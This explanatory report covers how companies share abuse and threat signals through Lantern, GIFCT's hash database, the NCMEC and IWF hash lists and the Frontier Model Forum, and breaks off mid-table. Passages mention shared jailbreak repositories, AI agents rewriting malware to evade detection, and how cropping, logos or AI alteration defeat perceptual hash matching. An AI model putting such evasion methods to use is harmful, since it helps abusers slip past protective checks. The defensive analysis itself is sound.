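# Which cross-company safety collaborations share usable information

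## What companies share and when it is usable

Competing technology companies run joint bodies to warn each other about abuse, attacks and dangerous AI capabilities. Social networks, game makers, file hosts, payment firms and AI developers take part. They need these warnings because a person banned by one company can carry on at another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and the people behind it may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

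In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an operation on ChatGPT that it named A2Z. The following year Anthropic disrupted an influence operation on its own model, Claude, and described it publicly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI recognised the actor behind A2Z from that description. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took the match as a sign that the actor was using both tools, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's action drove the actor to Claude.

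In 2024, an email address, payment detail or distinctive prompt from OpenAI might well have helped Anthropic, because Anthropic could have searched its own records for it. The label A2Z would not have helped, nor would a remark that propagandists were turning to chatbots. In a separate phishing case, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A single address can link accounts at different companies, even if the companies know nothing of each other.

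In one child-safety case, Meta did share details that another company could use. It found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual abuse material. Meta reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. It also shared Discord handles, web addresses and other information through Lantern, a programme in which companies share leads about offenders. Roblox, a games platform, used Meta's material to find alternate accounts linked to a user it had earlier banned for child exploitation content, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Some of what Meta sent matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, so it confirmed their earlier decisions but didn't stop any further abuse.

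### Four kinds of shared information

Most of what companies exchange, by volume, is machine-readable signals. A signal is a single item that may point to abuse, in a form that software can compare with a company's own records. The standard example is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that lets a company recognise the file without receiving it. Security teams similarly exchange indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of a cyberattack, such as a malicious network address.

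Case leads go to a human investigator. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide* gives usernames, payment identifiers and web addresses as examples of what a lead may contain, but an investigator also needs to know what the person did. In another of Meta's cases, Block, the company behind Cash App, relied on Meta for that context. Payments for abuse material look much like any other payments, and the Tech Coalition judged that Block would have had difficulty spotting them without Meta's help. Leads of this sort are scarce. Of the 983,602 signals that companies shared through Lantern in 2025, 96% were web addresses and hashes, and less than 1% were account information. Yet the Brazilian case depended partly on account handles, so the size of a database is a poor measure of its usefulness.

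Technical findings describe weaknesses in a product, regardless of who exploits them. A jailbreak, for instance, is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and one that works on one company's model may work on another's. The *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. A company that receives a repository can test its own model against it and fix the safeguards that fail.

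Some collaborations also share general advice. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) gives its members a portal called Compass, which holds guidebooks, analytical briefs and a wiki about past attacks, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). A good guidebook can improve a safety team's work for years, but it will rarely lead the team to a particular account immediately.

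### Five tests of a shared item

Usable information is information that is specific, timely and permitted enough for the receiving company to find or stop something on its own service. Five questions show whether an item, and the body that carries it, comes up to that standard:

1. Is the item specific enough to act on?
2. How long is the delay between one company's detection and another company's ability to act?
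3. How many of the relevant companies receive it?
4. May they lawfully act on it?
5. Does anyone report the outcome?

Shared information first needs to be specific, because a company can search only for what it can describe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns of "low-value noise", meaning information that reaches people without context, priority or clear relevance to their decisions. Lantern tries to prevent this by requiring every signal to have at least one tag from a common vocabulary, so that the recipient can sort it. The Tech Coalition also wants members to send several signals about the same offender, since each extra signal raises the chance of a match.

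How long a warning stays useful depends on the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one way to attack AI companies and tried it on roughly thirty of them in about four days. A warning from the first target would have been very useful the next morning but almost useless a week later. The report also describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it, so a hash of the old version would catch only old copies.

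Delays also occur at the receiving end. In 2025, only five companies connected to Lantern by API, which lets their software fetch signals directly. Another 22 relied on a user interface, where a signal may wait until an employee checks for it, and four had not finished setting up access.

An item's reach depends on which companies receive it as well as how many. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies have used the Frontier Model Forum to share signs of distillation. Distillation is the training of one AI model on another's outputs, and these companies treat it as an attack when it breaks their terms. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese developers of spreading their requests over several providers so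 that no single provider would detect them. The agencies list Grok among the models affected. Grok's developer was not one of the Forum's six members as of May 2026, so a warning that reached all six could still have missed a company that needed it.

Permission to share and use information depends on contracts as well as on antitrust and privacy law. A Lantern member may share a signal only if the law, the programme's agreement and the member's own published terms allow it, and if sharing is necessary and proportionate to the violation. The recipient must then find a breach of its own rules before it acts. Litton wrote in *Announcing Lantern* that a signal is a clue, not proof. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits recipients to nine categories of use, all for safety or security. A company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen its safeguards or build a safety evaluation,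 but not for general product work.

Companies disclose the outcomes of sharing least. After disabling the accounts of Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI "shared relevant indicators with industry partners", but its account of the case does not include what the partners found. If receiving companies reported what they found or did because of a signal, senders would learn which items are worth sending again. Lantern asks its members for such reports but does not require them.

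The hash of a known abuse image and an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks are contrasting examples of how the tests apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed the letter in August 2026 (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The signatories saw a narrow "defenders' window" for strengthening security before the attacks become more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

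| Test | Hash of a known abuse image | Warning that attacks are rising |
|---|---|---|
| Specific enough? | Yes: software can compare it with every upload | No: it gives a company nothing to search for |
| Delay | Depends on how often the list and its users update | None after publication |
| Relevant recipients | Companies with access to the list | Anyone who follows the news |
| Lawful to act? | Generally, within the list's terms | Yes |
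| Outcome | A company can count matches and removals | Hardly anyone could trace a blocked attack to it |

The warning does well on delay, reach and permission, but it is not usable because it isn't specific, and doing well on the other tests can't make up for that. The letter may still persuade governments and boards to spend money on defence. The hash finds only copies of a file that somebody has already identified, so it doesn't help with new images or with the person who uploads them.

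### Hubs, direct contact and pledges

Many of the joint bodies keep a hub, a shared store or platform where companies deposit items for others to collect. A company can share an item without knowing who will find it useful, and companies that join later can search what is already there. Mistakes also stay in the hub until someone removes them, and on Lantern only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it.

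NCMEC, founded in 1984, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity founded in 1996, supply online companies with hashes of child sexual abuse images. StopNCII.org, which another British charity launched in 2021, lets adults create hashes of their own intimate images and sends them to participating platforms. GIFCT, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, keeps a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and texts (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2024*). It also coordinates its members when an attack has an online element. It had 39 member companies in 2025 (GIFCT, *2025 Annual Member Forum*, 2025).

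The Tech Coalition, an industry association for child safety, launched its Lantern programme in 2023 with Discord, Google, Mega, Meta, Quora, Roblox, Snap and Twitch. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a platform that Meta built. By mid-2026 it had 35 participants, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Payment firms and other financial institutions can receive signals but not contribute them. Governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot join.

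Companies share information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies that each serve one sector and grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive. The retail and hospitality center had 333 core member organisations at the end of 2025 (RH-ISAC, 2026).

AI developers started later. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since March 2025 they have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to AI models and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). In July 2026 the US government announced a separate group for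 AI developers and providers of essential services to exchange information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

An investigator at one company can contact an investigator at another directly, without a shared database. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the choice of recipient to the sender. Direct contact can be the fastest way to share information and can include the most context, but it reaches only the companies the sender thinks of. A hub can also support direct sharing. When the offender is a minor, the Tech Coalition works with Lantern members to limit the signal to the company it directly concerns.

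Companies also share information by publishing it, which is how OpenAI recognised the A2Z actor. Anyone can read a public threat report, including the people it describes, but it may come late. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company had disrupted as early as December 2025.

A public pledge may not include a channel for sharing data. In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord set up no shared database. Signatories could still warn each other through existing channels or new ones they built, but their signatures do not show that any of them did.

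### Sharing with rivals and reporting to a regulator

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, goes in several directions, and aims to prevent incidents. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It usually goes only from company to authority, and usually because a law or an order requires it. Warning competitors therefore does not inform the government. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and receiving a report does not give an authority the staff to do this.

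The distinction matters for near-misses. Suppose a developer's own testers find a jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological instructions, and the developer fixes it before anyone outside has used it. There may be no incident to report, yet other developers would want the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such cases better, and that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing body can trigger a duty to report. Reporting duties would fall on the Forum's members, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow, but the argument about incentives is still plausible. In slides of the same title for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, the Forum states that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

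Child safety offers some evidence that companies can both report to authorities and share information with each other. A Lantern member that finds illegal material reports it to the proper authorities and then adds suitable signals to the hub, where a tag can record the NCMEC report number. The duty to report arises from what the member finds on its own service. Sharing signals with other companies doesn't add to that duty, so the duty gives members no legal reason to withhold them.

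## Fingerprint lists for child abuse and intimate images

When a company reports an abuse image to NCMEC, the report can lead other companies to block the same image. US law requires American companies to report such material once they know of it, but the rest of the process is mostly voluntary. The hash lists of NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and StopNCII.org use the same matching technique as GIFCT's database of terrorist material and the hashes that companies share through Lantern.

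### From one image to a block at another company

Suppose a moderator at a photo-sharing service finds an abuse image that isn't on any list. The service removes it and sends it to NCMEC, where software checks whether the same image has come in before. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in during 2025 were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. If the image is new, an analyst labels it by type of content and by the child's apparent age. Analysts look at an image at least three times before NCMEC adds the image's hash to the list that companies receive.

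A second company then downloads the list. Its software hashes each image users upload and checks the list for a match. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the comparison runs in the background on the company's servers and the company handles any match under its own policy. It may block the upload at once or ask a reviewer to look first. It then removes the file and makes its own report to the authorities.

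The slowest step limits how soon a shared hash is used. If the second company downloads the list once a week, a hash can sit unused for up to seven days. That delay matters much more for an intimate picture that a former partner posted this morning than for the oldest material. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have turned up more than 1.4 million times in the reports it receives, and another week makes little difference in a case like that.

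### Exact and perceptual hashes

MD5 is an exact hash. It turns a file's bytes into a 128-bit code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. Two different files will practically never share a code by accident, so a match is strong evidence that the files are identical. But images rarely stay identical when people share them. Messaging apps compress them, websites convert them to other formats, and offenders add text or logos. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, point out that exact hashes are useless for finding these near-copies.

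Perceptual hashes describe what a picture looks like. The two best-known are PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses free of charge for child protection, and PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019. According to the documentation of one PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, the program shrinks the image, turns it grey and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then uses a mathematical transform to express the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps only the 256 coarsest. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1 in the hash, and the others become 0s. Compressing an image barely changes its hash, because compression mostly alters fine detail, which the program discards.

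Software compares two PDQ hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. PDQ's specification recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. Under that rule, a copy at distance 40 does not count as a match, even if anyone could see that it is the same picture.

Dalins and his co-authors, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten real investigations, using a threshold of 30 bits. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, and adding text made little difference. But a large opaque logo in the corner stopped just over half of the images from matching, and cropping away less than 5% of a picture was enough to lose the match. Tilting a picture by more than about five degrees had a similar effect. PDQ can produce extra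 hashes for rotated and mirrored versions, but the closest of these still differed from a cropped image's hash by about 57 bits on average. To catch such copies, a company would have to raise its threshold to nearly 60 bits and accept more false matches.

People without a license from Microsoft can't easily run the same test on PhotoDNA. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) therefore left it out of their comparison in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, although they call it the de facto standard for finding abuse images.

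### False matches at a billion uploads a day

If PDQ's bits behaved like independent coin tosses, false matches would not be a problem. The distance between two unrelated images would average 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so a distance of 31 would be twelve standard deviations below the average, with a probability of roughly one in 10³⁷. A company that compared a billion uploads a day with a list of 12 million hashes would make 1.2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons daily and would still never expect a false match.

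Real pictures are less random than that. Many are mostly black, share a layout, or show a head and shoulders against a plain wall. McKeown and Buchanan compared unrelated photographs from Flickr about 50 million times and found that PDQ's distances clustered tightly around half the bits, which is reassuring. But 50 million is a tiny sample beside 1.2 × 10¹⁶. Even if none of the comparisons had fallen within the threshold, the result would be statistically consistent with a false-match rate of one in 17 million per comparison. At that rate, about half of all uploads would falsely match something on a list of 12 million. The true rate is surely far lower, but only companies that run the matching at full scale can measure it.

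This example therefore uses assumed rates. A company receives a billion images a day, and 10,000 of them are copies of images on the list. It can choose a strict, medium or loose threshold.

| Threshold | False matches per upload | False matches a day | Copies missed | Copies missed a day | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 20% | 2,000 | Over 99.9% |
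| Middling | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Loose | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 5% | 500 | About 0.1% |

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) provides a precedent for the loose setting. It describes an experiment in which the researchers loosened PDQ's threshold to about 83 bits to catch more altered images, and about 1% of harmless images then matched. In the example, moving from the middling to the loose threshold finds 500 more copies each day and adds almost ten million false matches. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each false match, the additional ones would take about 83,000 hours a day to review, compared with about eight hours for those at the middling threshold.

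The share of matches that are real also depends on how much abuse material a service carries. If only 100 of the billion uploads were copies, the middle threshold would find 90 of them and still produce 1,000 false matches. So a threshold that suits a file host with a serious abuse problem may overwhelm the reviewers at a service with very little. A company can require a match under two kinds of hash before it acts. This removes many false matches, but it misses every copy that either hash fails to match.

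### Who fills the lists and who uses them

| | NCMEC | IWF | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds items | NCMEC's analysts; companies also contribute hashes | IWF's assessors, partly from a UK police database | The adult shown in the image |
| Who checks them first | Analysts, at least three times | A human assessor, with a separate quality team | Nobody |
| Which companies use them | 78 at the end of 2025 | 54 subscribing members in 2025 | Platforms that have joined the scheme |

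NCMEC shared more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. Most of the underlying material comes from companies' reports, and some companies also supply hashes. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company hashes new abuse material it finds and passes the hashes to NCMEC for other providers to use.

The IWF's list is smaller but more detailed. In 2025 its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 new ones to the list, bringing the total to 3,224,085 hashes, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The rest of the work went into checking and improving older entries. Each entry records how severe the abuse is and how the image or video fits the laws of several countries. This helps with the question of permission, because an image that is criminal in Britain may not be criminal everywhere. Non-member companies can use the list through a tool called Image Intercept.

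According to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes are also available through NCMEC's platform. A company may therefore need only one connection to get both lists, and adding the 78 users of one list to the 54 users of the other would count some companies twice. Both organisations publish the size of their lists and the number of companies using them. Their 2025 figures do not include how often the lists change or how often companies fetch the changes, so it is unknown how long new hashes take to reach companies.

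StopNCII differs more because the hash is made on the person's own device and the image never leaves it, so victims don't have to show the picture to a stranger to get help. This also means that nobody has confirmed what the hash represents. Someone could submit the hash of a news photograph or a picture of a politician, and a platform would find out only by looking at the matching upload. Victims also need a copy of the image to make a hash, so the service can't help someone who has only heard that a picture is circulating. NCMEC runs a comparable service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

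Just over 300 companies reported abuse to NCMEC in 2025, about four times as many as took its hashes. Some of the others may match against hashes from elsewhere. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* gives figures for the 57 members that answered a survey. PhotoDNA was the most common image system, used by 37 members. Another 21 used Safer Hash, from the child-safety charity Thorn, and 13 used PDQ, with many companies running more than one system. Twenty-two members matched against the IWF's list. These companies chose to join a child-safety association, so adoption across the whole industry is probably lower. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom's codes now require services to use hash matching, according to the IWF.

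### Making video hashes compatible

Video hashing lags behind image hashing. In 2025, 13 of the 57 members had no video hashing, down from 17 the year before. The others used several systems, including Safer Hash (15 members), Google's CSAI Match (12) and PhotoDNA for Video (10), and a hash from one system can't be matched against hashes from another. Software can't convert hashes between systems because a hash doesn't contain the video, so someone who has the original must compute a new hash in each format.

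In a project that began in March 2022, NCMEC and Thorn took more than 220,000 known abuse videos and hashed them again in formats that Google's and Meta's systems can read, according to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. By the end of 2025 the project had covered more than 784,000 videos, 435,000 of them in that year. This is probably the easiest way to improve any hash list, since the videos were already known and the only obstacle was the format. A backlog may well remain, because companies sent NCMEC 7.3 million unique videos in 2025, though not all of them will have turned out to be abuse material.

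### New images, wrong entries and outside checks

A hash list always misses the first upload of a new image. New images probably make up a larger share of what circulates than NCMEC's figures suggest. In 2025, 52% of the images and 72% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC were repeats. These figures seem to support defenders of hash matching, who say that most of what circulates is old, but companies that search using lists of old material are bound to find old material.

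Generative AI widens the gap. NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. It can hash each of them to detect copies, but an offender with an image generator can make a new picture every time. Some offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse images, and a large enough change will move the hash past the matching threshold. To find unfamiliar material, companies use classifiers, which are models that estimate whether an image shows abuse. The number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. A person still needs to confirm what a classifier flags, and the confirmed image can then be added to a hash list.

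A wrong entry does more damage than a single moderator's mistake, because every company that uses the list may repeat it. The best evidence on how often entries are wrong comes from an audit that NCMEC commissioned. Over eight weeks in late 2023, nine moderators from the outsourcing firm Concentrix twice reviewed all 538,922 images and videos then on NCMEC's list. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the US legal definition of child pornography, five were cartoons, two videos would not play, and in two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

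That is a very low error rate, and the auditors checked every item instead of a sample. But they didn't test how companies match images against the list. Even if the list is almost perfect, a loose threshold at one company can produce thousands of false matches. The effect of a wrong entry also depends on how widely the image is shared. If one of the fifty was a popular picture of an adult, it could have flagged many innocent people before anyone removed it.

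Outsiders cannot repeat the audit on their own initiative. A person can learn nothing useful from reading a hash, and viewing the images behind it is illegal for almost everyone. NCMEC invited Concentrix's moderators, who worked inside an NCMEC building after background checks. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* calls the audit the first of its kind for any such list. The IWF relies on its own quality team. StopNCII has no central collection of images to audit, so each platform has to do the checking.

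### Voluntary scanning in the European Union

In the EU, a company needs an exemption from the rules on confidential communications to match private messages against a hash list. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because the EU's institutions could not agree on an extension. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. The Council, which represents the member states, approved a replacement on 23 July, so voluntary scanning is lawful again, within limits, until 3 April 2028 (dates from CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026).

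The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) sets out the conditions of the exemption. It covers webmail and messaging services, but not audio or any end-to-end encrypted communication. A person must confirm new material before the company reports it, but this doesn't apply to copies of material already identified, which makes the accuracy of the list more important. Companies must also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. The first reports are due in early 2027 and could provide figures from actual use, which laboratory tests cannot.

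Permanent rules are still under negotiation, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. A leaked German diplomatic cable sets out the positions, as described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net community, 2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches to cover only known images and only specific users, with approval in advance. This would fundamentally change hash matching, which works by checking everyone's uploads against a list. A company that could check only named suspects would rarely discover an offender it didn't already suspect.

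Encryption is also back in dispute. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but the Irish presidency of the Council has proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, as Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow scanning on people's own devices before messages are encrypted. It also argues that searching everyone's messages without suspicion does not become lawful just because a company does it voluntarily. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, by the campaigner Breyer (2026).

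On the other side, NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that reports linked to the EU fell by about 58% when the legal bar on scanning first applied, in December 2020. This is good evidence that scanning produces a large share of the reports. It is weaker evidence of how many children scanning protects, because many reports concern old images or lack the details that police need.

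### How long images stay online

A hash list stops copies only on services that use it. Elsewhere, someone has to find the image and ask the host to take it down. INHOPE, a network of 57 national hotlines in 52 countries, does much of this work. Its *Annual Report 2025* credits the presence of a local member with cutting removal times "from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days".

Those figures compare the best case inside the network with the worst case outside it. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), a summary of its launch event, drops the words "as little as" and gives 1.4 days as the response time within the network. But in INHOPE's own data, only 10% of the web addresses whose removal the hotlines logged in 2025 came down within a day, and 69% took more than a week. INHOPE cautions that staff enter these times by hand and treat the task as a low priority, so the true times may be shorter.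 Countries without a hotline may also have weaker laws or less cooperative hosts, in which case a new hotline would not bring their removal times down to 1.4 days.

The hotlines seem to be quick. Hosting companies received 76% of the addresses the same day, so most of the recorded delay came after the warning arrived. Forums now account for 62% of reports, and their operators often move the material to a new host in another country as soon as the old one removes it. NCMEC, which sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, reports an average removal time of 2.6 days.

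## Sharing terrorist material during and after an attack

A hotline can take days to get a host to remove an abuse image, but companies have hours at most to respond to a live-streamed attack, because people immediately copy the video and alter it to get past filters. GIFCT, the industry forum against terrorist content, uses its hash-sharing database and its Incident Response Framework for this. Under the framework, GIFCT alerts members to an attack and, if the attacker made a video, lets them add its hashes to the database.

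### The database and its labels

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 PDF texts), with an average of about six hashes per item. An item is a cluster of files that look identical or nearly identical to the human eye. Members can add both exact and perceptual hashes.

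The database held about 408,000 distinct items in 2024, which GIFCT reported as a rise of 38,000 over 2023. In 2025 it gained 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items barely changed. Much of the growth in hashes probably came from further versions of pictures and videos already in the database. Members also delete entries, though, so they may still have added plenty of new material.

Any member that has signed GIFCT's information-sharing agreement can add hashes, as can GIFCT staff. Governments have no access, according to GIFCT's *Explainers*. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are doing so, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Dropbox and Zoom. Several of them share an owner. None of the seven members that joined in 2025, which include TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, is on the list. A new hash can therefore reach fewer companies than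 GIFCT's total of 39 members suggests.

Labels show the recipient why an item is in the database. About 92% of hashes are labelled by type of behaviour. Three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. About 13% of all hashes have a label for a particular attack. A label can also refer to a group on the UN sanctions list.

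GIFCT lets each member decide what to do when its software finds a match, so one company may delete a video that another leaves up with a warning. In GIFCT's illustration, the company that finds the match sends the file to a human reviewer and then applies its own policy. Adding a hash doesn't itself remove content from other companies' services.

### From first alert to closing

GIFCT and its members alerted each other to 113 violent incidents in 2025 and activated the framework for 14 of them. During the alert stage, they try to establish what happened and whether the attacker left anything online.

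If the attacker or an accomplice has made a video or other content, GIFCT can declare a Perpetrator Content Incident. Its Operating Board, which consists of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and, for 2026, Discord and Twitch, must formally approve the declaration. GIFCT then notifies all members, reviews the content and informs the governments concerned. After a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, in April 2023, GIFCT alerted the US government and its own advisory committee (GIFCT, 2023). It also alerted the people who run the crisis protocols of the European Union and of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content.

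Members can now add hashes of the attacker's material under a label for that attack, and other members can search their services for copies. GIFCT closes the activation once enough time has passed since the violence and members' reports on upload attempts justify closing it. The Louisville activation closed at 4 a.m. the next day. After closing an activation, GIFCT still lets members add hashes, sends them a bulletin about the attack, and holds a debrief with governments and civil society groups.

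The number of hashes per attack ranges from three for Louisville to 119,764 for a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. The 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, account for 90,772. A high count may mean that people made many altered copies, or that members searched harder and hashed each copy in several ways.

### Buffalo, 14 May 2022

The shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, is one of the best-documented activations. The gunman killed ten people, injured three, and streamed the attack on Twitch. According to the state attorney general's findings, as The Root reported them, the stream ran for 24 minutes, mostly showing him driving to the supermarket. Twitch stopped it about two minutes after he shot the first person, and no more than 28 people watched any of it live.

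The timeline below combines those findings with the starting time given by ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. It also draws on the GIFCT (2022) statement issued in the attack's aftermath and the debrief in GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May, 2:30 p.m. | The shooting begins |
| About 2:32 p.m. | Twitch cuts the stream |
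| Before 4:52 p.m. | GIFCT and its members exchange information about the attack |
| 4:52 p.m. | GIFCT activates its protocol, and members can start sharing hashes |
| 6:04 p.m. | GIFCT announces the activation publicly |
| 15 May, 6:31 p.m. | GIFCT closes the activation; members have added about 870 distinct items |
| Following days | Copies are still online |

Twitch reacted quickly, but New York's attorney general still wanted it to do more. FIRE objected to her livestreaming proposals on free-speech grounds in *In wake of Buffalo shooting, New York AG's livestreaming policy recommendations threaten*. The longer delay came after the stream ended. For about two hours and twenty minutes, other companies could not get a hash from the database, and anyone with a recording could upload it elsewhere.

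GIFCT's inclusion rules probably account for part of that delay. The gunman did not belong to a group on the UN list, so his video qualified for the database only once GIFCT had activated the protocol. To do that, GIFCT had to establish that the video came from the attacker or an accomplice and showed murder or attempted murder. It also had to establish that the video was on a member's platform, or was so widely available that its spread was inevitable. Lack of practice is a less likely explanation, since GIFCT had rehearsed this scenario with its members four days earlier. Members already knew about the attack, so they could still have searched their own services by hand during the wait.

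The 870 items consisted of about 740 images and 130 videos. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) reported that screenshots were also circulating, which may help explain why images outnumbered videos. GIFCT took the total as evidence of "significant adversarial attempts to produce many variants", but acknowledged that it does not show how often people uploaded or watched the material.

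By the end of 2025, the Buffalo label covered 46,280 hashes. At the database's average of six hashes per item, 870 items would account for only about 5,000 of them. Unless the Buffalo clusters are unusually large, members added most of these hashes after the activation had closed and kept finding variants long after the emergency.

Hash sharing did not remove all copies of the footage from GIFCT members' services. ADL found that the footage had spread quickly across platforms and stayed online for days, and noted that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube all belonged to GIFCT. Copies also circulated on Telegram, which was not a member, some in channels with more than 15,000 members. There is no total for the copies on member or non-member services, so nobody can tell what share GIFCT's members could have caught.

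GIFCT's debrief also found that the database could not yet take the gunman's manifesto as a PDF, or the web address of a page that hosted the video. If someone posted a Facebook link to a copy on another site, Facebook had no hash that would match the post. GIFCT had announced both additions in 2021 and hoped to have them working by late summer 2022. Its figures now include PDFs, but only 200. The inclusion rules allow web addresses, but GIFCT publishes no count of them, and a members' group still had rules for sharing them on its agenda in 2026.

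### The 2025 revision

Until September 2025 the framework ranked attacks on three levels. The highest, the Content Incident Protocol, was for video made by the attacker, as in Buffalo. A Content Incident covered the attacker's photographs, audio or text, and an Incident covered other attacks with a significant online element. GIFCT replaced these with three types that have no ranking, as GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* explains:

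- A Perpetrator Content Incident covers anything the attacker produced as part of the attack, and is the only type that opens the database to such material.
- A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who had a significant online presence but made no such material.
- An Incident Advisory covers events in which the facts are very unclear or which have no obvious end.

According to GIFCT, the change followed a review in which participants worried about AI-generated content after attacks and about people who radicalise themselves. A self-radicalised attacker may leave years of posts but no video. GIFCT (2025) says it also wanted to help members understand the context of an attack, which a hash can't convey.

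A company looking into an attacker's online past needs account names, links and the names of the communities he used. In 2025 a group of investigators from member companies concluded that GIFCT should add such signals to its hash sharing. GIFCT drafted a non-disclosure agreement to make that possible, but in May 2026 it still described the agreement's adoption as "anticipated". By then it had already introduced the Digital Footprint Incident, although members still lacked the agreement meant to let them exchange the most useful details.

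The revision also makes the number of activations a poor guide to how much material members share, so the table separately counts activations that let members add hashes of an attacker's content. The 2026 figures come from the log in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. The 2024 figures come from that year's annual report, because it includes activations for Mumbai and Aleppo that the log omits.

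| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 2 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 7 | 14 | 21 |
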